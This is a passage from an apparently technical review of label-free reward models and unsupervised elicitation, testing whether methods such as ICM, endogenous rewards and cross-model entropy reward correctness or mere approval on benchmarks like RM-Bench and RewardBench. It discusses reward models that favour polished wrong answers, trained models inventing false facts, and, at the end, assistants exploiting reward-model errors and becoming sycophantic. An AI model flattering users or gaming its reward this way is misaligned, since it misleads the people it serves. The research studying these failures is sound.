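A good method should give some claims neither a high nor a low truth score. Canavan and colleagues mixed GSM8K solutions with statements of political values, such as the claim that the law should treat gun ownership as a fundamental part of personal liberty. They used a language model to rewrite the political statements so that nobody could mark them objectively right or wrong. The ideal method would score correct solutions very high, incorrect ones very low, and political statements in between.

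To measure this, they calculated how much of the total variation in scores came from the maths:

$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(G) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{Var}(P) + \tfrac{1}{4}(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2}$$

Here $G$ stands for the scores on GSM8K, $P$ for the scores on political statements, and $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$ for their averages. The measure approaches 1 when the political scores all lie close to the maths average. It equals 0.5 when the two sets of scores have the same distribution.

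With Llama 3.1 70B, some methods ranked correct solutions above incorrect ones more than 80% of the time. No method without correct labels for the task reached a relative confidence of 0.6. If the average scores are equal, 0.6 means the political scores are about 82% as widely spread as the maths scores, so these methods were nearly as confident about values as about maths.

The measure can also be low when a method has not taken a side on the political questions. CCS mostly separated the maths from the politics, which pushed the two averages apart and lowered the measure. The researchers acknowledge that mixing such different material was artificial, and it gave the probes an unusually easy pattern to find.

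In a summary of the work titled *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) report that bootstrapped few-shot labelling came to classify all the politically liberal answers as correct. Liberal and conservative answers each form a coherent set, so the preference for liberal answers must have come from the model's default or from an accident early in the process.

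The same Llama base model produced the labels that matched Republican survey answers 90% of the time in *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, so it had learned about conservative opinion. The methods and questions were different, but together the two results suggest that a model can predict a group's views well when the prompt names the group and still mark those views as wrong when it doesn't. A label-free reward model could therefore lose a minority preference that its base model had learned.

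Confident labels on such questions may not match raters' approval either. If raters are evenly divided on gun ownership, a good predictor of their approval should score both answers near the middle. Labels that always favour the liberal side fit predicted approval only if most raters are liberal. Otherwise the reward model would have learned an opinion that reflects neither the typical rater's view nor any standard of quality.

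### Combining probes and adding easy examples

Canavan and colleagues tried two ways to fix the probes. They first combined many of them, hoping that at least some would pick up the wanted feature. They took 128 or 256 random directions in the model's activations, or the same number of PCA directions, and added up their scores. In one version, they added the probes one at a time and reversed any that agreed with the running total on half or fewer of the examples, so that the probes would not cancel each other out.

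Only ensembles of PCA probes avoided tracking political leaning on LIAR, but on Civil Comments they failed, as most of the other methods did. Combining probes helps if the obvious feature dominates a few of them and many of the others respond to the wanted one. If most of the probes respond to toxicity, combining them makes toxicity more dominant, which may explain the different results.

The second remedy added correct labels from a much easier task, in which each statement claims that one number is larger than another. The researchers trained one probe on these examples alone and another on these examples combined with the CCS objective. They also weighted an ensemble of probes by how well each did on the easy task. A short program can produce these labels without raters, so a reward model that used them could still count as label-free.

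The easy labels helped only sometimes. On LIAR, the probe trained only on number comparisons still followed political leaning when the prompt asked for truth. In the test with political statements, an ensemble weighted using the easy labels ranked maths solutions less well than it should have. In the version with the professor, the researchers also tried two adjustments to the probes' inputs and scores. One made no appreciable difference and the other made the results worse.

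Easy examples also can't separate quality from approval. Almost anyone can see that 67 is larger than 51, so a probe that detects truth and a probe that predicts what people would accept as true will give the same answers on every number comparison. The labels can rule out political leaning or punctuation as the meaning of "true", because those features don't vary with the size of a number. To rule out human opinion as well, the labelled examples would have to include questions that people tend to get wrong and whose answers somebody has checked by other means.

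## Likelihood-based rewards and tests that separate approval from correctness

ICM has a model judge which of two responses is better. Some other label-free rewards instead score a response by the probability a language model assigns to it. A probable response may be good, but it may also just be common, or the kind of text people like to read.

### A reward inside next-token prediction

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, argue that any model trained to predict the next token already contains a reward model, which they call the endogenous reward. Their argument comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward an expert is pursuing from what the expert does. Here the expert is whoever wrote the training text, and each token is an action. One established method searches for a score for every possible action, such that the expert's recorded actions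 become as probable as possible. Next-token training does the same with logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. The logits therefore already solve the inverse problem, and a standard formula turns them into a reward for each token:

$$\hat r(s_h, a_h) = \alpha \log \hat\pi(a_h \mid s_h) + V(s_h) - V(s_{h+1})$$

Here $s_h$ is the text so far, $a_h$ is the next token, $\hat\pi$ is the model's probability for it, $\alpha$ sets the scale, and $V$ is a single number that summarises all the logits at one point in the text. Over a whole response $\tau$ to a prompt $s_1$, the $V$ terms cancel except for the one at the start:

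$$\hat r(\tau) = \alpha \log \hat\pi(\tau \mid s_1) + V(s_1)$$

Two responses to the same prompt share the same $V(s_1)$, so the endogenous reward ranks them by their probability alone.

Suppose the training text answers the question about 1,001 with "Yes" 60 times and "No" 40 times, always in those words. With $\alpha$ at 1, a model that has learned the text perfectly gives "Yes", the wrong answer, a lead of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. The Bradley–Terry formula gives the same lead to a response that 60% of raters choose, so the writers of the text in effect take the raters' place.

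The reward can even favor an answer that most writers reject. If the correct answer is no, and 60% of writers give it in six equally common phrasings, each phrasing has a probability of 0.10. If the other 40% all write "Yes", that response is four times as likely as any correct one. The reward therefore favors the typical wording of an answer, which may be neither the best answer nor the one most people would give.

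### Treating writers as experts

Typical text is good only if its writers were good at what they were doing. Li, Xu and colleagues assume this by modelling the expert's behaviour as the best possible for some unknown true reward, apart from a controlled amount of randomness. Armstrong and Mindermann's work implies that if we assume people are near-optimal, we have to count their systematic mistakes as things they wanted.

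The assumption is more plausible for some kinds of text than others. Published proofs are mostly correct because their authors and reviewers checked them, while forum answers to a trick question might be mostly wrong. A large pretraining dataset contains both, and the prompt determines which kind the model imitates.

Li, Xu and colleagues tested how the prompt affects the endogenous reward, using preferences from four fields. The reward scored the academically preferred response higher 76.9% of the time with instructions for the academic field, but only 30.4% of the time, well below chance, with instructions for entertainment. It therefore measures how well a response fits the speaker or setting in the prompt, which is useful for personalisation but is not a fixed standard of quality.

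They also prove that the endogenous reward's preferences come close to the true reward's if the model's probabilities come close to the expert's. The difference between the two predicted probabilities of a preference is at most

$$\frac{\alpha H}{2}\,\varepsilon$$

where $H$ is the length of the response and $\varepsilon$ is the model's largest error in log-probability on any token in any context. With $\alpha$ at 1 and a response of 200 tokens, a worst error of just 0.01 gives a limit of 1. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so the theorem then guarantees nothing. It also measures closeness to the writers, and so inherits the assumption about them.

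Li, Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards from a fixed copy of itself, and its average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0% to 38.8%. In their example, the original model began to write nonsense towards the end of a solution, while the trained model solved the problem concisely. Rewarding typical text would discourage such rambling even if the reward could not recognise a correct proof. The researchers also warn that a model could reward itself for falsehoods that match its learned patterns.

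### A second model's surprise

A model that rewards its own most probable answers will reinforce the mistakes it makes with confidence. Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, use a second model from a different family as a "verifier". Their reward is the average log-probability of the response under the verifier:

$$r(y) = \frac{1}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} \log \pi_\phi(z_s \mid x, z_{<s})$$

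Here $x$ is the request, $z_1$ to $z_S$ are the tokens of the response $y$, and $\pi_\phi$ is the verifier. Cross-model entropy is this number with its sign reversed, so it is higher when the verifier assigns lower probabilities to the response's tokens. In one of the paper's examples, a thoughtful answer has an average entropy of 0.6 and an empty one 3.4, which correspond to typical token probabilities of 0.55 and 0.03.

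Averaging token log-probabilities instead of summing them can change which response scores higher. Suppose a short response has 50 tokens with a typical probability of 0.7, and a long one has 300 tokens with a typical probability of 0.8. Their total log-probabilities are −17.8 and −66.9, so the endogenous formula favours the short response. Their averages are −0.36 and −0.22, so cross-model entropy favours the long one. Neither score depends on whether the response is correct.

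For the total log-probability, Gorbett and Shirazi derive what training on the reward does to the model that writes the responses, the generator $\pi_\theta$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[\log \pi_\phi(y \mid x)] = -H(\pi_\theta) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_\phi)$$

The last term measures how far the generator's responses are from the verifier's, and $H$ measures how varied the generator's responses are. Training raises the reward by making the generator more like the verifier and less varied. In the limit, the generator would always give the verifier's single most probable response. Gorbett and Shirazi say that a penalty for moving away from the original generator limits this drift, although their listed settings set the penalty's weight to zero. They saw no collapse in their short runs and did not test longer ones.

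The method thus rewards text typical of the verifier. The experiments used instruction-tuned Gemma models, which, like other chat models, may pass on the preferences of earlier raters. The person running the method supplies no labels, but the method is probably not strictly label-free.

Two language models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged the results. On average, they preferred the trained version of Qwen2.5-0.5B to the original in 71.4% of comparisons, counting a tie as half a win. The figure was 61.2% for a Gemma base model and 55.0% for a Llama one. A small OLMo model trained this way won 44.0% of comparisons with a version trained on preference data, a result the paper describes as a match. In a separate test of different verifiers, the largest trained verifier produced a 70.0% win rate over the original Qwen model and one with random weights produced 55.8%, so some of the improvement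 evidently doesn't depend on what the verifier has learned.

None of these comparisons used an answer key. The printed samples include both gains and losses in accuracy. Asked for the French for "good evening", the trained OLMo model gave "bonsoir", while the version trained on preferences gave "Bonjour". Asked for the capital of Australia, a small Qwen model originally answered only "Canberra". After training, it added, falsely, that Canberra is the country's largest city and lies on the northern coast. A Llama model that had answered that it didn't know who first sang for the band Starship began to invent a history of the band after training. Gorbett and Shirazi count the last two samples as losses and acknowledge that their reward measures how unsurprising a response is, not whether it is correct.

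### Real continuations against mismatched ones

In a third approach, described in *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) train a reward model on mathematical text from ordinary web pages. They split each passage in two and treat the opening as a prompt. The real continuation is the chosen response, and the continuations of other openings in the same batch are the rejected ones. A batch of 32 passages thus gives 32 chosen responses and 992 rejected pairings. Training uses the Bradley–Terry formula, as with human votes, plus a penalty that keeps the scores from growing too large.

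In related work on images, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* that, under idealised conditions, the best score for a task like this reward model's is a log ratio. The ratio compares how common a response is among the chosen examples with how common it is among the rejected ones. If the rejected continuations come at random from unrelated passages, it measures how much more probable a response becomes after this prompt. This reward model does not learn which text is probable in general, and the invented probabilities below show how the ratio differs from likelihood.

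| Response to "Is 1,001 prime?" | Probability after the question | Probability after an unrelated passage | Log-likelihood | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, 1,001 is prime." | 0.006 | 0.000006 | −5.1 | 6.9 |
| "No, 7 divides 1,001." | 0.004 | 0.000004 | −5.5 | 6.9 |
| "Thank you for asking." | 0.02 | 0.002 | −3.9 | 2.3 |

Likelihood ranks the polite non-answer first. The ratio ranks both real answers far above it but doesn't separate them, because they are equally specific to the question. Li, Fan and colleagues say this kind of score measures topic association and can rank accurate and inaccurate responses on the same topic equally. It rewards relevance, which often coincides with quality and with human approval but is not the same as either.

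Reward models learn finer distinctions from harder negatives. When Fan and colleagues cut passages only between sentences, average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, rose by at most 0.8 points. Allowing cuts in the middle of a sentence raised the gain to 7.7 points. They think this is because more of the rejected continuations then came from the same document, so the model could no longer identify the correct one by topic alone.

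The reward models also helped train assistants in mathematics, but a control experiment shows that most of the gain did not come from training the reward models on web text. With a reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 3-billion-parameter Llama assistant improved from 26.8% to 42.0% on the MATH benchmark. With the same reward model before any training on web text, the assistant reached 39.9%, about 86% of that improvement. With two reward models trained on curated preferences, it reached 41.9% and 43.9%. Training on web text still improved the reward in every setting tested.

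### Benchmarks with separate answer keys

Testing whether any of these rewards tracks correctness requires a benchmark with answers that don't come from votes. Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) reports results for human preference and correctness separately. The preference part uses votes from Chatbot Arena users. The correctness part uses questions from existing benchmarks in mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and instruction following, and counts a response as correct if it matches the known answer or passes an automatic check.

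A gap between a reward model's preference and correctness scores on PPE is suggestive, but the two parts contain different questions, so one may be harder. Noise in the human votes also limits how high any model can score on preference. No pair in the benchmark has both a vote and an independently checked answer, so it offers no cases where the two disagree.

JudgeBench makes it harder to guess from style which answer is correct. Each pair contains a right and a wrong answer to a difficult question, both written by the same model, so a judge can't find the right one by favoring the style of a more capable model. The answer key comes from the datasets that supplied the questions, which cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. The main set has 350 pairs, so a score near 60% has a standard error of about 2.6 percentage points.

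RM-Bench varies style and substance independently. Each item has a correct response and a faulty one, each written in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. A hypothetical item might ask whether 1,001 is prime. The concise correct response is "No, 7 divides it." The elaborate wrong one has a heading, a list of small primes that supposedly don't divide 1,001, and a bold conclusion that the number is prime. Comparing these two is a "Hard" case because the wrong response has the more elaborate style. In "Normal" cases the styles match, and in "Easy" cases the correct response is more elaborate.

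The answer key for RM-Bench depends on the subject. Mathematics items have known answers, and tests show whether code works. For chat items, a language model put factual errors into responses and people checked the results. For safety items, the key records whether an assistant should refuse the request. Because the key doesn't use human preference votes, a low score on Hard cases shows that a reward model follows style too much, but not whether it follows style as closely as raters do.

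### What the scores show so far

Of the three text rewards, only the endogenous reward has a published result on any of these benchmarks. Li, Xu and colleagues tested it on RM-Bench, where guessing would score 50%.

| Reward | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 86.9% | 74.4% | 49.4% | 70.2% |
| The same model judging correctness ("generative verifier") | 70.7% | 65.3% | 57.8% | 64.6% |
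| Skywork reward model, 8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| Nemotron reward model, 340B | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 69.5% |

The paper emphasises average accuracy, on which the endogenous reward narrowly beats models trained on preference data. The Hard column is more useful for separating quality from approval, and there the endogenous reward does no better than guessing. If style alone decided a fixed share of comparisons and substance decided the rest, that share would equal the accuracy gap between Easy and Hard, which is 37.5% for the endogenous reward, 42.4% for Skywork and 12.9% for the generative verifier. This model is rough and underestimates the endogenous reward's accuracy on Normal cases, predicting only 68%. Still, the endogenous reward favours elaborate presentation even though its reward step uses no preference data.

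The generative verifier scores an answer by the probability the model assigns to "Yes" when asked a question such as whether the answer is correct. The same Qwen model depended on style much less when it scored answers this way, although its overall accuracy was lower. This is encouraging for ICM, whose prompts also ask the model to judge an explicit claim, but the evidence is indirect because ICM starts from a base model and compares pairs.

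The endogenous reward scored highest on safety (91.2%) and chat (84.7%). It scored only 56.7% on mathematics and 53.2% on code, where correctness can be checked against a known answer or a working program. The preference-trained Skywork model did slightly better on both, at 60.6% and 54.5%.

Every extra token lowers a response's total probability, so in theory the closed formula should favour concise responses and do well on Hard cases, but it favoured elaborate responses and did poorly on those cases. The formula assumes that $V$ is zero after the last token, which may not hold for a model's raw logits, so the scores may not have been simple log-probabilities. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's training as an assistant may also be why it scored elaborate answers higher. Repeating the experiment with a base model would help to test this explanation.

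No scores on PPE or JudgeBench appear to exist for the endogenous reward, cross-model entropy, web-text reward models or reward models trained on ICM's labels. The last three also appear to have no published scores on RM-Bench. *WildReward* (2026) reports scores on all three benchmarks for InternLM2-20B-reward, a conventional reward model that can serve as a baseline for the missing scores. It scored 61.0% on PPE's human preferences, 63.0% on PPE's correctness part, 64.3% on JudgeBench and 62.8% on the Hard cases of RM-Bench. WildReward's own models learn from users' reactions in real conversations. This avoids annotated preference pairs but still trains the models on human approval, so their scores can't substitute for the missing ones.

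Any future scores will also need a check for contamination, which *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) lists among the weaknesses of current benchmarks. Likelihood-based rewards are particularly vulnerable because, if a benchmark's correct responses appeared in the training text, the model will assign them high probability without judging whether they are correct.

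### Separate scores for reward models that judge images

The clearest comparison of correctness and preference comes from reward models that judge responses about pictures. Li, Fan and colleagues took web captions and changed one fact in most of them, for example turning "two brown horses beside a red fence" into "two brown horses beside a blue fence". They then trained a small linear layer, or "head", on the internal activations of Qwen3-VL models, whose weights they kept fixed, to score the original caption above the altered one. They compared the heads with a judge that scores responses by log-likelihood. One of their tests, Multimodal RewardBench, scores correctness and preference separately.

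| Judge | Correctness | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Label-free head, 32B model | 72.6% | 63.6% |
| Label-free head, 4B model | 71.3% | 62.1% |
| Log-likelihood, 4B model | 44.9% | 55.8% |
| GPT-4o | 62.6% | 69.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.6% | 67.8% |

The label-free heads did better on correctness than on preference, while the two commercial models did better on preference. With the same 4-billion-parameter model, replacing likelihood with the trained head raised the correctness score by 26 points but the preference score by only 6. This result would be expected if a model learns to check facts from altered captions but not from likelihood.

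Three things weaken the conclusion. The benchmark's answers come from human labels, so its correctness scores may reflect some of the raters' mistakes. The researchers also used this benchmark to choose which layer of each model the head should read, so the method relied on some labelled data and the heads' scores may be inflated. Finally, the underlying models had all been instruction-tuned. Still, the heads' advantage on correctness is large, and it is hard to attribute to better prediction of approval because they scored lower than the commercial models on preference.

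Altered captions can replace labels because the original captions are usually right. In a simplified model, Li, Fan and colleagues show that if a fraction $\eta$ of the originals are correct, the ideal score is higher for a correct statement than for an incorrect one by $\ln\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$. This difference is about 2.2 when 90% of the originals are correct, but it would be −0.4 at 40%, so the reward would be higher for the error. People rarely mistake the colour of a fence when they can see it, but for common misconceptions most of the original text may be wrong. In that case, this method would learn the shared mistake, as ICM might.

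An overall score can hide such differences. The researchers trained two heads on different parts of the altered captions, divided by how strongly each change affected another image model. The heads scored nearly the same on the benchmark's main categories, at 59.7% and 60.3%. But the second head was better on a separate test of spotting statements that the picture contradicts (78.4% against 72.0%), while the first was better on reasoning (63.4% against 56.8%).

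### What fills the gap when labels say little

Length is a common fallback. In a 2026 study of corrupted preference labels, reward models' scores tracked the length of responses more closely as corruption rose. If corruption means flipping a random fraction $c$ of the labels, then a rule that agrees with the clean labels at a rate $a$ agrees with the corrupted ones at a rate of

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \left(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)(1 - 2c)$$

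The rule "choose the longer response" matches 62% of the Alpaca raters' choices. Flipping 40% of those labels would reduce the match to 52.4%, so the corrupted labels would give less support to length. Scores that track length more closely despite this probably reflect what was already easy for the model to use.

The heads for images show a similar default. In two-thirds of their training pairs, both captions had the same length, and in the rest the altered caption was about 5% shorter. On a safety category in which Li, Fan and colleagues found that length decides the results, the head on a 2-billion-parameter model scored 99.8% and the head on an 8-billion-parameter model scored 18.7%. One head favoured longer responses and the other shorter ones, despite the same kind of training. Since the pairs contained little information about length, the direction of the bias depended mostly on the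 underlying model.

A reward head can also learn other irrelevant differences if its training pairs contain them. One head was trained on pairs in which a caption written by a person counted as better than one written by a model. It scored 36% on Multimodal RewardBench, well below guessing, and when choosing among a model's captions, it picked ones with more invented details. It had probably learned to tell human-written captions from model-written ones. ICM's training pairs could have the same weakness if the better responses in a dataset mostly come from one model.

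Rewards made from token probabilities may also depend too much on wording. Some developers train an assistant directly on preference pairs and then use it as an "implicit" reward model, which scores a response by how much more probable training has made it. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, found that such models rely more on superficial token-level cues than reward models that read the same network's activations through a linear layer. They also lose more accuracy when responses are reworded without changing their meaning. For example, training that makes "1,001 is composite" more probable need not make "1,001 isn't prime" much more probable, although the two sentences make the same claim.

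Those implicit reward models learned from preference labels, so the finding applies only by analogy to the endogenous reward and cross-model entropy. But both also add up the probabilities of particular tokens. Researchers could test for the same weakness by rewording the two responses in each RM-Bench item while keeping their claims and style fixed. A reward that tracked correctness would still rank most pairs the same way.

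## Assistants trained against label-free reward models

Benchmarks measure how often a reward model picks the better of two finished responses, but developers build reward models to train assistants. Wen and colleagues have twice used ICM to do this at Anthropic. They reported one training run in June 2025 and replaced it with another when they revised their paper. Each run produced two assistants, one trained against a label-free reward model and the other against a reward model trained on human labels. Anthropic's production reward models then graded the assistants, so it is hard to tell whether either gave better answers or just more agreeable ones.

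### Two training runs

For the June 2025 run, Wen and colleagues built their reward models on Claude 3 Haiku. They used ICM to label 6,000 examples, then extended the labels to nearly 400,000 examples. More than 98% of the labels came from the extension, which probably copied any consistent mistake in the original 6,000. Wen and colleagues tested the reward models on the benchmark from *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024), where each item has a request, a better response and a worse one. The label-free reward model picked the better response 75.0% of the time, while the one trained on human labels did so 72.2% of the time.

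The researchers then trained assistants from the base version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The judge preferred the label-free assistant to the human-supervised one in 60% of comparisons. The public release of Claude 3.5 Haiku won 92% of comparisons against the same human-supervised assistant. In the Bradley–Terry formula, these rates correspond to leads of about 0.4 and 2.4 in log-odds, so the label-free assistant's lead was about a sixth of the public release's. If the formula holds, the public release would beat the label-free assistant about 88% of the time.

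The revised paper describes a run with a newer model, far fewer examples and the variant of ICM that uses fine-tuning.

| | June 2025 run | Run in the revised paper |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for the label-free reward model | 6,000 from ICM, extended to nearly 400,000 | 5,000 pairs labelled with scalable ICM |
| Reward model built on | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude 4 Sonnet |
| Assistant built on | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude 4 Sonnet |
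| Judge | Claude 3.5 Sonnet preference model | Claude 4 Opus reward model |
| Label-free assistant against the human-supervised one | Won 60% of comparisons | Equal on average, higher on chat and safety, lower on maths and code |

Both assistants in the later run trained for 250,000 episodes on a mixture of maths, code and instruction-following tasks. The one trained against the label-free reward model learned faster, about 2.5 times as fast on chat. If that ratio held throughout, it would have matched the other assistant's final chat score after about 100,000 episodes.

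In their original abstract, Wen and colleagues wrote that both the reward model and the assistant "outperform their human-supervised counterparts". The revised abstract now says that the assistant matches its counterpart on average. Anthropic's blog post reports only the June 2025 run, so its readers will come away with the stronger claim. Too much changed between the runs to say why the assistant's lead disappeared.

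### Fewer human labels or better ones

The revised paper also tests the reward models by themselves on RewardBench. With 512 preference pairs, ICM's average accuracy was 63% with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the base model and 74% with Claude 4 Sonnet. With 5,000 pairs, the averages were 69% and 79%.

Wen and colleagues emphasise that training on 5,000 pairs labelled by ICM gave better results than training on 512 pairs labelled by people, by 15.2% on Haiku and 6% on Sonnet. If those figures are percentage points, the models trained on human labels scored about 54% and 73%. With 512 pairs each, ICM would then still win on Haiku, 63% to 54%, but the two would be almost level on Sonnet. Most of the 6-point advantage on Sonnet would therefore come from ICM having about ten times as many examples. Being able to use more examples is still a real advantage when human labels are expensive and unlabelled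 pairs are cheap.

When both methods had 5,000 pairs, ICM was slightly ahead on Haiku but behind on Sonnet. Sonnet, the more capable base model, evidently learned something from the human labels that it didn't supply by itself. Wen and colleagues still expect label-free methods to do better than human labels once models are far better than people at the task. That may happen, but of these two models, ICM compared less well with human labels on the more capable one.

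The Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels was 66% accurate on two difficult sets, Chat-Hard and a "debiased" set of maths problems, while most of the other reward models were close to chance. What this gap means depends on what the pairs contain.

### What the pairs contain

Lambert and colleagues assembled RewardBench's main sections from existing datasets and some new material. A reward model that simply preferred the more impressive response would do well on some of the pairs and badly on others.

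| Section | Pairs | Better response | Worse response | Which response looks better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | From a stronger model, or highly rated | From a weaker model, or poorly rated | Usually the better one |
| Chat-Hard | 456 | Does what the request asks | In 319 pairs, written or chosen to mislead a judge | Usually the worse one |
| Safety | 740 | A refusal in 490 pairs, an answer in 250 | Harmful text, or a needless refusal | Depends on the request |
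| Maths | 447 | A person's correct solution | A language model's incorrect solution | The worse one is usually longer |
| Code | 984 | A working program | A program with a bug | Hardly any difference |

Code is the cleanest test of correctness because the two programs in a pair often differ by only one or two tokens, so a reward model can't choose by tone or layout and has to detect the bug. On Safety, a reward model that always favoured refusals would be right on about 66% of the pairs without distinguishing dangerous requests from harmless ones.

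A reward model can score much higher on Chat than on Chat-Hard, or the reverse. Starling-RM-34B, a conventional reward model, scored 96.9% on Chat but 57.2% on Chat-Hard. When Lambert and colleagues used the chat model Qwen1.5-14B-Chat as an implicit reward model, it scored 57.3% on Chat but 70.2% on Chat-Hard. A strong preference for polished answers would produce Starling's pattern, but Qwen's result shows that a reward model can avoid some of Chat-Hard's traps even when it does poorly on ordinary comparisons.

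The maths pairs have a different flaw. In *RewardBench*, people wrote the correct solutions and GPT-4 wrote the incorrect ones, and people write more concisely. *AceMath* (2024) suggests that this difference may partly explain why some reward models score above 95% on these pairs. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) also reports the concern that correct solutions consistently have fewer steps. RewardMath, a newer set, places a GPT-4 rewrite of each correct solution among nine incorrect solutions by language models. Most reward models pick the correct one about 30% of the time or less, compared with 10% for guessing.

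Wen and colleagues' "debiased" maths set presumably removes a cue of this kind. *RM-Bench* (2024) shows that this can be done, since its concise correct solutions to maths problems average 319 tokens and its concise incorrect ones 321. Near-chance accuracy on pairs like these would mean that a reward model can't tell a correct solution from an incorrect one without length as a cue.

### The traps in Chat-Hard

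LLMBar, a benchmark for judges that Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) describe in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*, supplies 419 of Chat-Hard's 456 pairs. They wanted pairs with an objectively better response, which they define as the one that does what the instruction asks. Of the 419 pairs, 100 are corrected examples from older preference datasets, and the other 319 are designed to mislead the judge.

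The researchers made the traps in four ways:

- For 134 pairs, they found a similar but different request in the same dataset. A weaker model answered the actual request, and the worse response was an answer to the other request, usually by a stronger model.
- For 92 pairs, GPT-4 wrote the altered request and ChatGPT answered it.
- For 47 pairs, GPT-4 wrote a response that looked good but was unhelpful or wrong.
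- They wrote the last 46 by hand.

In the most common type of trap, a user might ask for three uses of vinegar in cleaning. The better response would be a bare list of three uses, and the worse one would be a friendly, well-organised answer about cooking with vinegar.

Zeng and colleagues then had four judges based on ChatGPT compare each pair in both orders, giving eight verdicts per pair. They threw out any pair on which most verdicts were correct and checked the rest by hand. The more attractive response in a trap is therefore usually the wrong one, at least by ChatGPT's taste. People may share that taste, since Zeng and colleagues say that human judges are also often biased towards the more engaging response. But careful readers can resist it, as two of the paper's authors who had not seen the labels judged the same 60 traps and agreed on 57.

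A reward model trained on crowdworkers' votes did much worse. Zeng and colleagues tested one from AlpacaFarm, whose votes also appear to underlie the Alpaca comparison. It scored 70% on the ordinary LLMBar pairs but averaged 38% over the four kinds of trap. Guessing would score about 50%, so the reward model tended to pick the wrong response in the traps, as a predictor of hurried approval would be expected to do.

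For this reason, "near chance" on Chat-Hard as a whole is ambiguous. A reward model would score about 50% if it chose at random on every pair, or if it got 90% of the 137 ordinary pairs right but only a third of the 319 traps. Starling averaged 57.2%, but it scored about 91% on the ordinary pairs and 31% on the traps made from similar requests. If the human-labelled Sonnet model also got 90% of the ordinary pairs right, its overall score of 66% would mean that it got about 44% of the traps wrong. Separate scores for ordinary pairs and traps would show whether a label-free reward model near 50% was choosing at random or preferring the attractive answer.

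### Approval or better labels?

In the later run, the label-free assistant did better on chat and worse on maths and code. This looks like a sign that the reward model learned to predict human approval, because an agreeable manner counts for a lot in chat but shouldn't in maths or code. Wen and colleagues suspect a simpler cause, that the production-grade human labels were of higher quality on "crisp reasoning tasks".

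The first explanation has a problem, because the rival reward model also learned approval, as it was designed to. It predicted the choices of Anthropic's labellers, yet it did best on Chat-Hard, where attractive wrong answers are most common. Those labellers must have chosen responses that followed the request often enough for the model to learn that preference. The label-free reward model may have learned approval too, but if so, it was the approval of a less careful audience, perhaps the average reader whose opinions fill the pretraining text. Canavan and colleagues tested techniques for unsupervised elicitation on a set of challenges, including ignoring a feature more salient than the wanted one, and found that no technique met them reliably.

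On maths, the authors' explanation fits better. Labellers can check an answer or run a program, so their labels may be close to an answer key. ICM's labels come from a model that can't work through a problem before labelling it, so the reward model trained on them may have been unable to recognise correct solutions. Its near-chance accuracy on the debiased maths pairs suggests this inability. If it scored impressive but wrong solutions above correct ones, its accuracy should fall below 50% on pairs that contain them. The preference-trained Skywork model also did poorly on RM-Bench's maths and code, so the weakness isn't unique to label-free methods.

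Good labels can't be the whole explanation, because the Haiku reward models used the same kind of human labels without overtaking ICM. A base model also has to be able to learn from the labels. Better labels on maths don't explain why the label-free assistant did better on chat. Perhaps people's votes on chat are so noisy that ICM's more coherent labels are easier to learn from, even if they are no more accurate. Or perhaps the label-free reward model gave higher scores to a style that the judge also preferred.

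Anthropic could separate these explanations by testing its reward models on the maths items in *RM-Bench*. A reward model that lacked skill would choose at random between a polished wrong solution and a plain right one, while one that predicted careless approval would choose the polished solution well over half the time. Anthropic could also test the authors' suspicion by replacing the production labels on maths with quick votes from crowdworkers. If they are right, the human-supervised model should then lose its lead.

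### When errors on pairs matter in training

In the later run, the label-free assistant also learned about 2.5 times as fast on Chat-Hard's prompts, which seems to contradict the finding that most of the reward models were near chance on Chat-Hard's pairs.

Researchers test a reward model on RewardBench by giving it the prepared pair of responses and checking which one it scores higher. To test the assistants, Wen and colleagues used only the prompts, had each assistant write a new response, and passed that response to the judge. Most of the traps depend on a response that answers the wrong question, but an assistant asked about cleaning with vinegar seldom writes about cooking with it. A high score on Chat-Hard prompts is therefore no evidence that an assistant, or the reward model used to train it, would recognize an attractive wrong answer.

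For the same reason, a reward model's accuracy on pairs of responses may not predict how useful it is in training. When Lambert and colleagues released RewardBench, they called linking the two a crucial next step. Models score about 20 points lower on average on its successor, *RewardBench 2*, and Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) report that these scores correlate closely with performance in later use.

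In a discussion under the online post about ICM, one commenter worried that an overconfident reward model would make an assistant more likely to exploit its mistakes. A respondent replied that this sort of overconfidence only multiplies every score by a constant, which leaves the ranking of responses unchanged, and that trouble usually comes from reward models that rate bad responses above good ones. The respondent predicted that such rescaling would not have kept OpenAI from building sycophantic models, which flatter or agree with users too readily. If that is right, a few consistent errors in favour of flattery could do more damage than many random ones, while barely lowering average accuracy.

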